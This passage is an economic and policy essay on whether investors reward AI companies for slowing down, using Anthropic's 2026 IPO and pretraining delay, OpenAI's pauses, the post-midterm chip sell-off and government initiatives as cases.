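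Amodei also argues that responsible behaviour can benefit a company commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The pressure comes mainly from staff and customers, but anything that attracts both should eventually please shareholders too.

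Some investors might welcome a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* quotes Ted Parkhill, who runs Incline Investment Management, as saying that the market is "moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI". An investor who thinks companies are overspending on computing could be glad to see them spend less.

### What a one-day price move can show

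A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, after allowing for risk and for the wait. An accident affects it only through the company's own losses. Suppose a company is worth $V$ and would lose all of it in a disaster that would also cost outsiders $H$, for which they could not recover anything. A delay costs the company $c$ in postponed profit and lowers the chance of the disaster by $d$. Then

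$$\text{gain to shareholders} = dV - c$$
$$\text{gain to everyone} = d(V+H) - c$$

A company worth $1,200 billion, roughly Anthropic's market value in late November, can serve as an example. (Press figures for that value use a smaller share count than the IPO valuation did.) If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, postponing all of them by six weeks lowers the company's value by about 1.2%, or $14 billion. If the delay cuts the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, shareholders gain $6 billion from the added safety, for a net loss of $8 billion. If the disaster would cost outsiders $10,000 billion, the delay is worth $50 billion to them. The share price should fall by about 0.7%, even though society is $42 billion better off.

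A company's shares may also rise because investors expect a delay to win over regulators or save money, even if it does nothing for safety. A price move therefore shows whether investors think caution will be profitable, which affects whether companies will keep choosing it, but it does not measure danger.

Even that reading requires separating one piece of news from everything else that happened on the same day. Economists usually estimate

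$$\text{abnormal return} = R - \beta R_m$$

where $R$ is the share's return that day, $R_m$ is the market's return, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market. Estimating $\beta$ takes months of prices. Anthropic had been trading for only six days before it announced its delay, and OpenAI has no public share price at all.

### Slowing down in private

Anthropic was still a private company when its loosened safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped its unconditional promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that stopping alone could leave less careful developers to set the pace.

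The change is consistent with the view that competition makes companies less cautious, but it offers little evidence about investors. Anthropic had announced $30 billion of new funding at a $380 billion valuation twelve days earlier, so the old pledge had not kept investors away, unless they already knew that Anthropic was about to drop it.

OpenAI's pauses give a similar result. In August it said it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused further training and much other work with its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

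The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. A company prepares a sale of that size for longer than a day, and the valuation was the price OpenAI hoped to get, not one that investors had paid, so the report does not show that investors rewarded caution. OpenAI's revenue was also growing quickly. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put its recurring revenue near $70 billion a year, while press reports in mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. At most, the reports show that OpenAI still hoped for a much higher price after two months of pauses.

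### Chip makers and the price of a slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in making models more capable. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that the extra time would be useful now because current models, unlike those of 2023, are good enough to reveal what goes wrong. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies slow down without giving up commercial advantage.

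Chip shares fell after the essay. Shareholders had reason to worry, since slower AI companies may buy fewer chips, and a chip maker gains little from the goodwill a careful AI developer might earn. But the wider market was weak too. According to Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026), the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell in November for the third month in a row, so September's fall was part of a longer decline.

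Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, nevertheless reached a record share price in October. One likely reason is that few people expected a real slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei, but President Trump refused and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Alberto Romero concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the slowdown would not happen. He took Amodei's essay at face value but noted that some readers saw it as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

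Investors reacted much more strongly when they thought governments might impose limits. In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in several states backed restrictions on data centres. NDTV Profit's *Micron, AMD, SanDisk, Nvidia Crack Up To 10% At Open* reports that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to halt data centre construction immediately.

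On 4 November share prices rose overall, in the best rally after a midterm election in 44 years, according to Gioino's *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). Chip makers fell at the opening, but large technology companies held up because investors bet that slower construction would limit their spending. On 5 November nearly everything fell. HeadTopics' *AI stocks tumble worldwide as US midterm results spark regulation fears* reported that the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Philadelphia index of chip makers lost 12.2%. Technology shares lost more than $2 trillion in value, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026).

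The losses are consistent with investors expecting data-centre construction to slow. During trading on 5 November, CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, fell by 11% and 15%, while Amazon fell by 3.3% and Alphabet, Google's parent, by 1.5%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expected to add in 2028. In a slowdown, companies that sell or rent out computing would lose orders, while companies that buy it would at least save money.

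The election was only one cause. Investors knew the result on Wednesday, but most of the selling came on Thursday. The chip designer Qualcomm also fell 9% that day on weak smartphone sales. Charu Chanana, a strategist at the investment bank Saxo, thought borrowed money and crowded positions had amplified real uncertainty. Many investors held the same shares, and those who had borrowed to buy them had to sell once prices dropped.

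The sell-off supports the view that investors dislike limits on growth, at least when the limits affect suppliers whose shares they own. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to a common rule on AI development itself, because the threatened limits concerned land, water and electricity and would have applied to careful and careless developers alike. A rule that only made every lab train more slowly might hurt chip makers and still raise the labs' combined value, as it does in Gan's race model.

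### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock exchange

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, while AI shares were still unsettled. That day, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The shares nevertheless opened about a third above the offer price.

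| Date | Share price | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 (offer price) | Anthropic set the price of its IPO |
| 19 November | $111.50 (first trade) | Protest in San Francisco |
| 25 November | $73.85 (lowest point) | AI shares falling, turmoil among Nvidia's leaders |
| 27 November | $91.88 (close) | AI shares recovering, up roughly 11% on the day |
| 30 November | $106.45 (close) | Amodei announced the delay, up 15.9% on the day |
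| 3 December | $121.04 (close) | Up 8.3% on the day |

Most of the prices from before the delay are from *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell by a third from their first traded price in four trading days, which shows how much they could move without any news about safety.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and to better align the model with human intentions. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

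Amodei called six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's model gives this some support, since a lab that fell six weeks behind two level rivals would lose about 3% of its value. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research continued during the delay. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models.

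METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about as much progress in a year as it would previously have made in 92 weeks.

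Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that day, adding close to $200 billion to its market value. The rise counts against the simple claim that investors punish any company that slows down. It is weaker evidence that they reward caution than it may seem, because there were several other reasons for the shares to rise.

Investors were buying AI shares generally. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, gained 1.45%. Alphabet gained more than 7%, although it is an imperfect comparison because it owns part of Anthropic. Anthropic's shares had also risen roughly 11% on the previous trading day, before anyone outside the company knew of the delay.

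Index funds had a separate reason to buy. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was due to add Anthropic on 1 December, and EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) linked the earlier rise to this. Funds that copy an index usually buy a new member near the end of trading on the day before it joins, which was 30 November. The timing of the rise fits this pattern, since nearly half of the day's gain came after 11:30, when the delay was no longer news. The shares were up roughly 7% at the open and 8.5% at 11:30, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St rises as AI rebound continues, though November losses loom* (2026).

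OpenAI may also have helped when its leaders proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system could exceed human intelligence, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. The delay would look less costly to investors who thought Anthropic's main rival might slow down too. Unconfirmed rumours also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Some experts dismissed them, but investors who believed them might have read the delay as a sign of a more powerful product.

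MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed the delay as bad news for the shares, and index buying and an analyst's higher revenue estimate as good news. This is only a program's sorting of headlines, but the share price is consistent with it. A six-week delay probably moves the price by a few per cent in either direction, and these shares moved by 8% or more on several days for other reasons. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) counted six daily gains in a row up to 3 December, only one of which came on the day of the announcement.

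A harder test would be a decision that cut current revenue, such as withdrawing a popular model for several months. None of the 2026 pauses did this to a publicly traded company. Anthropic's founders could also ignore a fall in the share price because their votes protect them, so the market's reaction matters more for an AI developer whose shareholders can replace its board.

### The White House, the Pentagon and a voluntary accord

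In September, according to Romero, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month he promised never to "stifle" the technology. His argument applies the reasoning of the race models to a country instead of a company.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls on dangerous AI, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, has no legal penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. It may still help, because auditors who work inside several companies could show each one whether the others are keeping their promises. That information matters for pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

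Anthropic's policy change in February shows that voluntary promises are weak, since a company can rewrite them when competitors get close. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a binding law. It would require companies to assess risks before training a model and before selling it, with testing by government agencies or organisations they license. It would also block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels until their safety had improved to match. He suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own, which fits his claim that companies will do more if their rivals must do the same.

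The American government has also pressed a company to be less cautious. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic loosened its pause policy three days before that deadline. When the company refused the Pentagon's demand, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

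Pentagon officials argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces may use a tool, and that laws already govern surveillance and weapons. Hart and his co-authors had a similar worry about private owners of nuclear weapons. But the state also used its power as a customer to remove a safeguard, and a rival supplier took the business within hours. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, then running at about $14 billion a year, so the company could afford to refuse. Refusing would have been much harder for a supplier that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income.

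### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2025 US President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The department is to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models that speed up research. The order itself provided no money, and the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Genesis resembles the government's early support for computing more than it does the Manhattan Project, because private companies still build the most capable general models and decide when to train them.

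In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence before China could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would end up running such a project. He thought that start-ups could not protect their models from foreign spies, and that a technology with decisive military power needed a proper chain of command. He also thought a secure national lead would let the builders slow down for safety at the critical moment.

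The race models offer some support for merging competing AI companies into a single public project, provided the project put safety ahead of speed, because the merger would end the domestic race. A public project would also remove the pressure of suppliers' bills and shareholders' expectations.

The main argument against a state bid for a monopoly on superintelligence is that a rival country would respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such a bid would alarm China, which might sabotage it or race harder. The race would then be between two governments, whose enmity and secrecy would make it harder to slow. China and the United States have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start on that problem.

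Another objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power, because no competitor could check the people who ran it. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill made this argument in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), and they also doubted that a single project would slow the race with China. The secrecy and momentum of the original Manhattan Project give some support to both points. People harmed by a state project would also find it harder to sue.

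Money is a smaller obstacle than the comparison suggests. In its peak year, the atomic bomb project took a share of American output that would equal roughly $125 billion today, only a little more than Anthropic alone raised from its share sales in November. The government could match that sum, but it would have to compete for chips and engineers with companies that can raise as much themselves. It would probably have to take over private laboratories or contract with them, as the army contracted with DuPont in 1942, and the contractors would then keep many of the same staff and suppliers.
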